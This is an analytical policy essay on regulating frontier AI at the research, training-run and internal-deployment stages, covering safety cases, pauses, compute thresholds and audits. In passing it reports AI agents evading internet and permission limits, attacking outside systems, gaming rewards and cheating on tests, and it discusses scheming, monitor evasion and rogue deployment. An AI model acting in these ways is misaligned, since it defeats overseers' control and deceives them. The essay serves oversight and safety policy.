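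This argument is somewhat weaker if the most valuable improvements help large training runs most, as Gundlach and colleagues found, because capping the size of runs would then also limit what many new ideas could achieve. But the draft's cap is about 75 times higher than the amount of computation at which they calculated those large gains, so better algorithms could still matter a lot under the cap. Their findings don't cover the brain-like systems in the third reason.

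### Which research would be forbidden?

The draft restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. It allows work on particular applications if that work does not advance general abilities. Under these rules, a careful official could have classed the transformer paper as permitted, because it addressed machine translation, a particular application.

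Scher and colleagues anticipate some of this. They would let the technical body move the boundaries as it learned more and answer questions from researchers unsure where their work fell. That would help once a method's importance was clear, although by then its developers would already understand it. A broader definition would catch more ideas early, but it would also stop much ordinary computer science. Scher and colleagues hope the restrictions would do little damage outside AI and concede that they may have to be fairly broad within it.

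Safety research would suffer because it often uses the same methods as capabilities research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, showed how to train a system from people's judgements about which of two outputs was better. They aimed to make AI do what people want when nobody can write the goal down precisely. OpenAI later used the technique to turn its language models into ChatGPT. An official judging the original paper could correctly have called it either safety research or an improvement in general training methods.

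Alder's researcher would have the same difficulty, because a model that recovered from its mistakes would be both safer to rely on and more capable. The draft's exemption for applications does not obviously cover her work, since she is trying to improve models in general. The technical body could put her work in the monitored category and let her continue if she opened it to reviewers chosen by several governments. That review might slow her work, which is a serious drawback in an agreement whose whole purpose is to give safety researchers more time. Scher and colleagues could fairly answer that slower safety research is better than safety research that comes too late.

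### How would anyone notice?

Research on algorithms doesn't need a special building, and most of it looks like any other work at a computer, so Scher and colleagues propose watching the people who do it. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress at the frontier. Officials would interview people who had worked on forbidden subjects, track where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

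Interviews would raise the same problem as lie detectors. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 researchers are secretly doing forbidden work, and interviewers correctly suspect eight of them but wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. About 250 innocent researchers would then be under suspicion. Investigators could probably clear most of them by looking at their work, but that would mean searching the private research of hundreds of scientists who had done nothing wrong. The authors acknowledge that their agreement could help an authoritarian government, though they consider an uncontrolled race to superintelligence more dangerous in this respect too.

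Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, with its many researchers and chips. They are less hopeful about detecting a few people using ordinary hardware to develop a different kind of AI. Byrnes describes this scenario, and it is one of Scher and colleagues' reasons for restricting research at all. To stop such a group, the ban would rely heavily on deterrence and on the chance that one member would inform on the others. Most researchers would probably obey a clear law, and losing access to funding, colleagues and publications would slow the rest down, but a determined group could still carry on.

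Their most practical way to detect forbidden research is to inspect training runs rather than the research itself. Anyone training a model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would be allowed to use only methods on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar algorithm in a run, somebody must have developed it. A run at the lower end would take about a week on 16 H100 chips, so inspectors would see many projects far smaller than a frontier model. However, they would not detect a new idea until somebody tried it at that size.

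## Should oversight begin with large training runs?

A government could leave ideas and small experiments alone and step in when a company is about to commit tens of thousands of chips to one model. By then the company has a definite project with a budget, and the harm has usually not happened yet.

### Why a large run is convenient

Few companies can afford a very large training run. Suppose Alder plans a run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. Alder therefore needs about 70 million hours of chip time, or 32,000 chips running for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $140 million, before salaries and experiments. The chips and their cooling draw roughly 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes.

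Alder has to reserve chips for a large training run well ahead, so its managers could tell a regulator when the run will start. The regulator would have only a few companies to deal with. Alder can also pause a run and restart from its latest checkpoint, losing little but time, although 32,000 idle chips would cost it about $1.5 million a day.

A data centre large enough to train a frontier model shows up in satellite pictures, but from outside, training a model looks much like answering customers' questions. Companies can also split a training run between sites. An outsider could work out that Alder was able to train a frontier model, but would have to ask Alder, or whoever rents it the chips, whether it was doing so.

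### Notice before the run

The lightest duty is to tell the government before starting a large training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order required this for the largest runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Giving notice is a small burden on a company, apart from the risk that its plans leak to a rival. It gives a regulator time to prepare tests and ask questions, but doesn't make the run safer by itself.

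Reporting the size and dates of a training run would have revealed little about the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the prototype stood out for its persistence rather than its size. A useful notice would have had to describe what the training rewarded. A company may not decide that until pre-training is over, so the regulator would want a second notice before reinforcement learning begins.

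According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the law require companies to assess the risks before each new training run, which goes further than requiring them to give notice.

### A safety case for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases come from safety-critical industries and concern whether a system is safe to deploy. A safety case for training has to argue something different, because the finished model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. The company has to rely on what the model will have access to, how staff will monitor it, and how earlier models behaved.

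OpenAI published guidelines for this on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

- **Alignment training**, which aims to make the model act as its developers intend. Developers should clean up training tasks so that the model doesn't earn rewards by cheating, and penalise it when it tries.
- **Containment**, which limits what the model can reach. Developers should use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own systems and find the gaps.
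- **Monitoring**, which should detect misbehaviour as it happens, alert someone and pause the run automatically. Developers should store the agents' records where nobody can alter them.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

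OpenAI already had a safety case for at least one run, and it had just failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on the agent that contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, since an alert reached a human reviewer. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that staff who received the company's most serious alerts should pause the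 activity unless they could rule out a problem within 30 minutes.

The safety case showed which assumption had failed, though it did not prevent the incident. Other runs probably depended on the same assumption. An outside reviewer could also have asked beforehand how OpenAI knew that the model couldn't get online. When OpenAI later told teams of agents to look for ways out of its research systems, they found several, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. A reviewer who had insisted on that exercise before the run might have prevented the incident.

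Someone also has to judge whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Letting a regulator decide would remove the conflict of interest in company leaders judging their own models, but companies might then write their arguments to satisfy the regulator. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone can write requirements for them that a reluctant company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another that it uses itself.

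### Tests at checkpoints

Once a run is under way, an overseer can test the model instead of relying on predictions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies commonly specify when to test models, which can include during training as well as before and after deployment. The interval between tests matters because a model can change quickly. Alder's checkpoints went from exploiting 4 known flaws to 19 in three weeks, and a company that tested every two months could have missed the whole change.

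Checkpoints also let a company undo some of the training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed, losing three days of training.

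An overseer can inspect the training tasks as well as the model. Reinforcement learning uses "environments", each a task with a way of scoring it, and a badly made one may reward cheating. By April Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so it stopped all changes to them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. To see how much such problems mattered, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. Neither the model before this training nor several public models behaved as badly in the same tests.

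This is perhaps the best evidence for outside review during training. A reviewer can check whether a task rewards cheating without having to predict what the model will be able to do. Checking this would take a lot of work, though, and Anthropic's own reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Tests of the model can also miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the breaches it later discovered. It has since added a test that gives the model a badly configured task with no permitted solution. OpenAI based a new test on the Hugging Face attack. It gives a model hard security tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and that the newer Astra never did.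 This result is encouraging, but both companies designed their tests after the incidents, when they knew what to look for.

### The pauses of 2026

METR also finds that companies set conditions in their policies for halting development, usually that a dangerous ability appears before the company has adequate safeguards. In 2026, the two leading American developers each stopped some training.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What continued |
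|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Other research and product work; smaller runs went ahead before the largest one |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still paused at the end of August | Training on lower-risk environments |
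| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research |

These pauses show that a company can stop a large run and restart it later. They also had no obvious disastrous effect on business. On 1 September, four days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have moved the price, but the announcement evidently did not cause investors to panic.

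OpenAI says that tightening its research systems was very expensive and delayed frontier research. It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers. The work OpenAI paused seems to have included safety research, which it put first in line to resume. Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

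Each company also chose what to exempt. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training was going ahead in mid-August while the largest runs stayed on hold, which seems reasonable if danger depends on size. But when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It did not explain why, and the reason may be that it had not yet moved them to safer systems. Even so, a rule that applied only to the largest runs would have covered the run OpenAI considered ready and missed the smaller ones it was still holding back. Restricting a law to models "intended for deployment" would be a mistake, since OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the damage in July.

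Outsiders learned about most of this afterwards. In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. The statements are compatible, but anyone following the news between them would have thought that only OpenAI had stopped anything.

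Outsiders also could not easily tell whether a company was ready to resume training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in an earlier pilot review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

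So a company can pause if it wants to, at least for a few weeks. Nobody has yet tested whether a government could make an unwilling company stop, or whether a pause could last for a year while rivals kept going.

### Adding up the computation

A legal duty to give notice or write a safety case needs a rule about which runs count, and the usual choice is a compute threshold. Developers estimate pre-training computation by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. If Alder trains 500 billion parameters on 27 trillion tokens, it uses about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. It then spends another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the result depends on whether the law adds the two:

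8 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶

Neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but together they do. California's law, which uses this figure, adds later training to the original run.

Adding them creates a timing problem. Alder reaches 10²⁶ two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning, when its agent can already exploit security flaws. A duty that began only then could not require a safety case before the run, so the law would have to use the planned total.

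The law would also have to define training. During reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts and learns from some of them. Suppose half of Alder's 3 × 10²⁵ operations went into writing those attempts. If its lawyers successfully argued that this was use of the model rather than training, the total would fall to 9.5 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold.

### What a threshold misses

A compute threshold usually applies to one model at a time, but Denain and Wu estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of released models. Alder could run 50 experiments of 2 × 10²⁴ operations each, using 10²⁶ in total, without any of them coming near the threshold. A duty on final runs would therefore not cover most of a company's experiments. People who want to protect research may regard this as an advantage, but it is a disadvantage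 if one of those experiments produces a capable agent.

Training computation is also an unreliable guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI was getting more from extra post-training than from a larger pre-training run. A computation threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted GPT-5, which is generally the stronger model. However, OpenAI doesn't publish these figures, and Epoch expected training computation to rise again with GPT-6.

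DeepSeek's V3 shows the same problem more clearly because the company published the numbers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek built its first widely used reasoning model on V3. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would probably have missed that model, even counting the reinforcement learning.

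In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that laws in several countries relied on the assumption that more pre-training was the path to more capable systems. The philosopher Toby Ord made a related argument the following month in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. A model can do better on a hard problem if it uses more computation to think about it when someone runs it. Its abilities then depend partly on how much computation the user will pay for, which is not included in a count of training operations.

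Ord thinks the consequences depend on where the extra computation goes. If customers use it, the first models to match people may be too expensive for most of them to use much, which gives society some time to adjust. But a company could also use it during training, by letting a model think at great length, training the next model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeating the process. Ord is less sure where that would lead, but it might result in AI systems improving themselves inside the company.

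Thresholds are still useful, because a company can estimate its computation before training starts, while abilities are hard to measure until there is a model to test. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Errors matter less when thresholds are used this way, because a harmless model that crosses the line only has to go through some tests, and the regulator can lower the line as training becomes more efficient. But each reduction brings in more companies, and eventually the regulator no longer has the short list of companies that made large runs an attractive place to begin oversight.

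In late November, OpenAI proposed that companies instead be required to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. OpenAI would base the levels mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and partly on other tests. A company could not escape such a rule by training more efficiently. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI published come from its own internal code, so nobody else can check them.

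### Making the company the trigger

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes instead to regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI, rather than particular models or uses. The law could cover companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research and development, for example. It could then address a company's security, experiments and internal use of AI without first determining which model had crossed a regulatory threshold.

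This suits the way these companies work. OpenAI's prototype, its customers' models and its half-trained checkpoints all ran on systems that the same people had to secure. A duty to isolate those systems would have covered all three, and Alder's lawyers could not have avoided it by arguing about what counts as training. Small companies would know that they were exempt.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would apply its rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The table applies these conditions to five hypothetical developers.

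| Invented developer | More than 10²⁵ operations? | Large enough company? | Covered by Anthropic's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, with $2 billion in R&D spending and a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A carmaker with $1.5 billion in AI R&D spending and only small models | No | Yes | No |
| A large AI company whose best agent took 9 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | No |
| A small company that publishes a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | No |
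| A start-up that finds a far more efficient method | No | No | No |

Requiring both conditions sensibly exempts the carmaker, but it also exempts the large company's efficient agent and the small company's downloadable model. A law that required only one of the two conditions would cover the agent and the model, but also the carmaker. Neither version would cover the start-up, the case that worries Byrnes. SSI would have been a borderline case in 2025. It had no revenue, so Anthropic's rule would have covered it only if it spent more than $1 billion on research and trained a large enough model.

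Companies could also manipulate triggers based on their total AI research spending. Accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research, which is difficult when the same engineer works on both products and experiments. A corporate group could stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, unless the law counted the subsidiaries' spending together. Spending is also a poor measure of danger, since a company that spends $300 million well can pose more risk than one that wastes $1 billion.

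A more basic limitation is that a company's size can determine who has duties but not when they should act. Alder is as large on the day its researcher writes her notes as on the day it starts a run with 32,000 chips. A law could use size to decide which companies to cover, then require a safety case before each major run, counting reinforcement learning as a separate run. Anthropic's June framework does not go that far, because it would give the government power only to block or deter deployment. By November, Amodei was also asking for a way to block the training of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

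## Should models be checked before companies use them internally?

After training a model, a company can delay its own staff's use of it, separately from any delay in releasing it. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Such a pause does not by itself keep a model out of the company's own systems, but a required check before internal deployment would do so until the model passed.

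### Dangers before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, contrasts AI with products such as cars and toys, for which testing before sale mainly protects the buyer. A powerful model can endanger the public while its developer is still the only user. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could pursue a goal nobody gave it, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers.

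Checking a model before staff use it would do little to prevent theft. A thief can take the parameters as soon as they exist, and METR notes that ending a training run doesn't remove the risk. Maheshwari and colleagues add that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than one already on sale. This risk is therefore a reason to secure the company's computers before training starts.

A check before internal use would do more against misuse, because the company could limit who gets the versions that comply with any request. But none of the known cases from 2026 involved a malicious employee, so there is little evidence of how likely such misuse is.

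METR described the danger from agents 18 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that danger now looks much less speculative. However, most of the 2026 breaches happened during training or testing, before a check on internal use would apply. METR asks companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and treats testing before widespread internal use as the minimum.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, which the evaluation organisation Apollo Research published in April 2025, gives a reason to expect weaker safeguards inside a company. A developer has a commercial reason to make its products safe for customers, but less reason to protect its staff in the same way, and safeguards that make a model less useful would slow its own work. Apollo also expects companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer, because a model that can replace scarce researchers may be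 worth more to a company if competitors and customers can't use it. The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but Maheshwari and colleagues think the wait before release has generally shortened since GPT-4, although companies often don't publish the dates.

### When AI does AI research

Internal use becomes part of research when a model helps to build the next one. Suppose Alder's agent writes training code for its successor, invents practice problems for it and marks its answers in safety tests. If the agent marks too generously, by mistake or on purpose, the successor will look safer than it is. Alder is using one model and developing another at the same time, so a law that exempted research but covered internal use would need to specify whether it covered this work. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it "remains an open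 question" whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all.

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", which materially shape the company's AI research, development or infrastructure. This includes models that customers can also buy, if staff use them for such tasks. That seems sensible, because a model that has passed its tests for answering customers may still be unsafe with access to the next model's training data.

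It is harder to say how much AI speeds up research. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, but research need not advance four times as fast. Suppose a project at Alder takes ten weeks, with four spent on staff work and six waiting for experiments to run. If staff work four times as fast, their part takes one week and the project takes seven, which is about 1.4 times as fast overall, unless the agent also finds a way to learn the same thing from fewer experiments.

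People can also misjudge their own productivity, and Anthropic's figure is self-reported. In a 2025 randomised trial, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the mistaken belief is a reason to measure productivity as well as ask people about it.

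Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a much higher bar for calling AI research automated. Research meets it if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Research also meets it if AI progresses at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. If computation still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold.

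In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the equivalent threshold in its earlier policy, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A check required only once research had become automated would therefore depend on something the company itself finds hard to measure. It would also miss agents that could corrupt research without speeding it up.

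### Apollo's recommendations

*AI Behind Closed Doors* makes five recommendations, all addressed to companies. Apollo first wants the safety policies that many developers already apply before release to cover internal use too. Qualified experts would test each highly advanced model for "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend, and for the ability to evade the company's controls. If the results were bad, the company would tighten restrictions or, in the extreme, not use the model. A scheming model might deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities, so Apollo expects that companies will eventually have to show that their controls would hold even if the tests had missed something.

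Apollo also recommends a written policy on who may use the model and for what. Security researchers with clearance might get full access, and sales staff little or none. The policy would cover both people and AI systems that use the model. A company could also cap the share of critical code that the model writes on its own.

To enforce these rules, Apollo proposes that a team of employees run the tests, apply the restrictions and report to a separate board, which would decide whether staff could use the model. The board could consist of outside experts or, if the model raised national security concerns, government officials. It could review usage daily and ask for further assessments.

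Apollo also recommends sharing information selectively. Before internal use begins, the company would describe the model's abilities and safeguards to the staff who will use it and to chosen government agencies. The public would get only an outline, because details might encourage rivals to race. METR puts more weight on telling the public, arguing that people have a right to prepare for what models can do. In its example, people who know that a model can produce convincing fake photographs can be suspicious of such pictures. Both concerns seem reasonable, and a company could announce an ability like that without revealing how it trained the model.

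Finally, Apollo wants companies and governments to prepare disaster plans together. A plan would take effect when an event disproved part of the company's safety case. At Alder, that would have happened when the agent bypassed its permissions. This trigger is a useful test of a safety case because the company has to state in advance what would show that the case was wrong.

### What a gate would contain

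Alder already had a partial gate. It wrote a safety case, restricted the agent's permissions and ran a second program to monitor it. The table shows what a fuller gate might have added.

| Part of the gate | What Alder would do | Effect on the episode with the login system |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Give the agent tasks it lacks permission to finish, on copies of company systems | Might have revealed beforehand that it looks for a way round |
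| Limits on access | Start with 20 staff and keep the agent away from systems that control permissions | Might have prevented it, depending on where the flaw was |
| Monitoring | Have a person review every alert the same day, and block the most serious actions automatically | Staff would probably have known within a day instead of a week |
| A named decision-maker | Make one executive, outside the team that wants the agent, sign the approval | Someone would have had to answer for the decision |
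| A fresh check | Repeat the tests after retraining, new permissions or an incident | The safety case would have covered the version in use |

The company could approve a model for specific uses and would not have to prove it safe for every purpose. Aviation has a similar permit. Apollo describes how a US manufacturer needs an experimental certificate before test-flying a new aircraft that nobody has bought. The certificate restricts the purpose and area of the flights and normally keeps them away from densely populated places. Alder could likewise approve its agent for repairing ordinary software and require a new decision before the agent works on training the next model.

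### What the companies do now

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for alignment problems for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff, according to Charnock and colleagues. A company can run many simulated tasks in a day and can feasibly repeat the check for every important version. But a day is very little time to learn how an agent behaves at work. Alder's agent didn't get around its permissions until its second month. Monitoring also takes longer than a day to test. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its agents, and found several new weaknesses.

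Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on its review process before internal deployment. The report's wider argument depends partly on the claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from internal use. Anthropic reads records automatically after the event and uses other measures, such as isolation and code review, to block actions. It acknowledges that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

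Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires such reports every three to six months. They must cover an internal model if Anthropic decides it could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models through misalignment or automated research. At a minimum, this includes any model doing "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic makes that decision between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

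The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about the risk, which could be some time after staff get the model. Staff first had Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. Under the present rule, if Anthropic had recognised the greater risk on the first day, it would have had to publish by 26 March, 12 days before the announcement but a month after internal use began. The policy also provides for later reports to review decisions about internal use made since the previous one, which is worthwhile but doesn't prevent staff from using a model before it has been checked.

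OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework applied to agents, including "significant agents deployed only internally", and the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, the framework also calls for safeguards that can withstand malicious insiders. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which they also cite, gives examples of safeguards for high-stakes internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, but it calls them illustrative, which is weaker than a commitment to use them. In their published policies, all three companies recognise the danger, but Anthropic has published the most about how it makes the decision.

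### What companies could tell outsiders

Charnock and colleagues propose questions for companies to answer about their internal models. They also consider why a company might be reluctant to answer.

| Subject | Example of a question | Reason for reluctance |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the internal model differ from public ones, for instance in cyberattack? | Rivals might learn of a new model and speed up their own work |
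| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | The answer might reveal valuable methods or attract criticism |
| Safeguards | How has the company tried to get round its own monitoring? | Attackers, or the model itself, might learn of a weakness |
| Governance | Who has access, and which uses does the company forbid? | Poor procedures might embarrass it |

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies give the public a summary and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted assessors. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many models a company had in internal use and for how long, but gave this lower priority. That may be a mistake, because the length of internal use is one of the few facts that would show how late a check at release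 would come.

Maheshwari and colleagues suggest turning such information into an argument about risk by asking whether an agent has the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. Its skills are the means, its behaviour in tests and real work gives evidence of motive, and its permissions and the quality of monitoring determine its opportunity. Serious harm requires all three, so a company can argue that a model is safe by showing that one is missing. As models become more skilled, companies have to rely more on showing a lack of motive, which is hard to test, or of opportunity, which they control. Maheshwari and colleagues ask the same questions about employees, but would put those answers in a confidential annex because a list of weaknesses could help a malicious insider.

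METR used the same approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considers whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR expected agents to become considerably better at this within months. Participation was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn before publication without the public knowing.

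Without this kind of access, outsiders cannot easily check what a company reports. Internal auditors could help. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes auditors who report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Banks and listed companies routinely have such auditors. In an AI company, they could examine the models, the systems around those models, or how the company makes decisions.

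An audit of a model gives the most direct evidence of its abilities, but goes out of date fastest and needs scarce experts. Access controls and lines of authority change more slowly, and auditors from other industries already know how to examine them. At OpenAI in September, staff were unsure whether an alert should have stopped a training run automatically. An auditor could have discovered this uncertainty beforehand with a drill, even without knowing much about the model. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining a chief auditor inside the company with outside specialists, because this limits how many outsiders see secrets and adds some independence.

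### Where testing ends and use begins

A release usually has a date, but a model can spread through a company gradually. Testers might give it to a few engineers, who connect it to more tools while the company keeps retraining it. Charnock and colleagues conclude that there may be no natural moment to report. For example, OpenAI described its episode with GitHub both as an evaluation and as internal use. A rule that applied from the start of "use" would encourage companies to describe internal use as testing.

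The company could instead tie the gate to an event that its computers record. For Alder, this might be the first time the agent receives credentials for a live company system, or the first time its code is used in training another model. Alder's testers could keep working on isolated copies without passing the gate. This gate would not have stopped the agents that escaped from tests in 2026, so the isolated copies would still need their own containment.

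If Alder retrains its agent every ten days and a full review takes two weeks, each review will be out of date by the time it is finished. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal to update a report when a change invalidates the existing safety case, and to make the new report longer if the added risk is greater. Alder could run automated tests on every version overnight and reserve the full review for a jump in ability, a new kind of permission or an incident. It would also have to compare each version with the last one that passed a full review, because small changes could otherwise add up to a large one without triggering another.

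### The cost to safety research

Safety researchers need early access to a model to find its faults, and they increasingly use models to do the work. A long review could delay the people best able to make the model safer. Anthropic argues more broadly in its policy that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

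That is a serious objection to a long pause by one company, but a much weaker objection to a test that takes a day or a legal duty that applies to all the leading developers. Apollo's access rules would also let safety researchers study the model before most of their colleagues could use it.

Exempting all safety research from the gate would go too far, though. Apollo quotes Google DeepMind's expectation that AI will eventually perform "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". A scheming model doing this work could cause great damage by producing reassuring results about itself or its successor. Researchers could safely get early access to the model to study it in isolation, but relying on it to judge other models should require the same approval as any other privileged task.

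### Who makes the decision?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. Both bodies must approve the assessment if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being risky anyway.

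Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the published report leaves out important information. The trust can request a review at other times. At least 200 employees also see the full report, which makes it harder for executives to hide a weak argument. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but it does not judge the decisions themselves.

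Anthropic can also change the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that people had relied on in important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new version's basic principle. Some flexibility is hard to avoid when nobody knows which tests the next model will need, but it means employees and the public have to trust the people who would lose most from a delay.

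Apollo's outside board would reduce that conflict of interest, although Apollo warns that the board's independence would depend on whether the company could overrule or disband it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A gate that the company designs and operates works only if the company is willing to hold the model back. California's law requires developers to follow their published plans for risks from internal use, but Maheshwari and colleagues point out that it sets no minimum standard for those plans.

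## Which stages do current laws and bills reach?

California requires companies to follow their own published plans. This duty is modest, but it makes California one of the few places where the law covers a company's internal use of AI. Most rules for frontier AI apply only once a model reaches customers. Kwon and Casper trace this to product safety law, where a company finishes a product before selling it and the danger comes from use outside the company.

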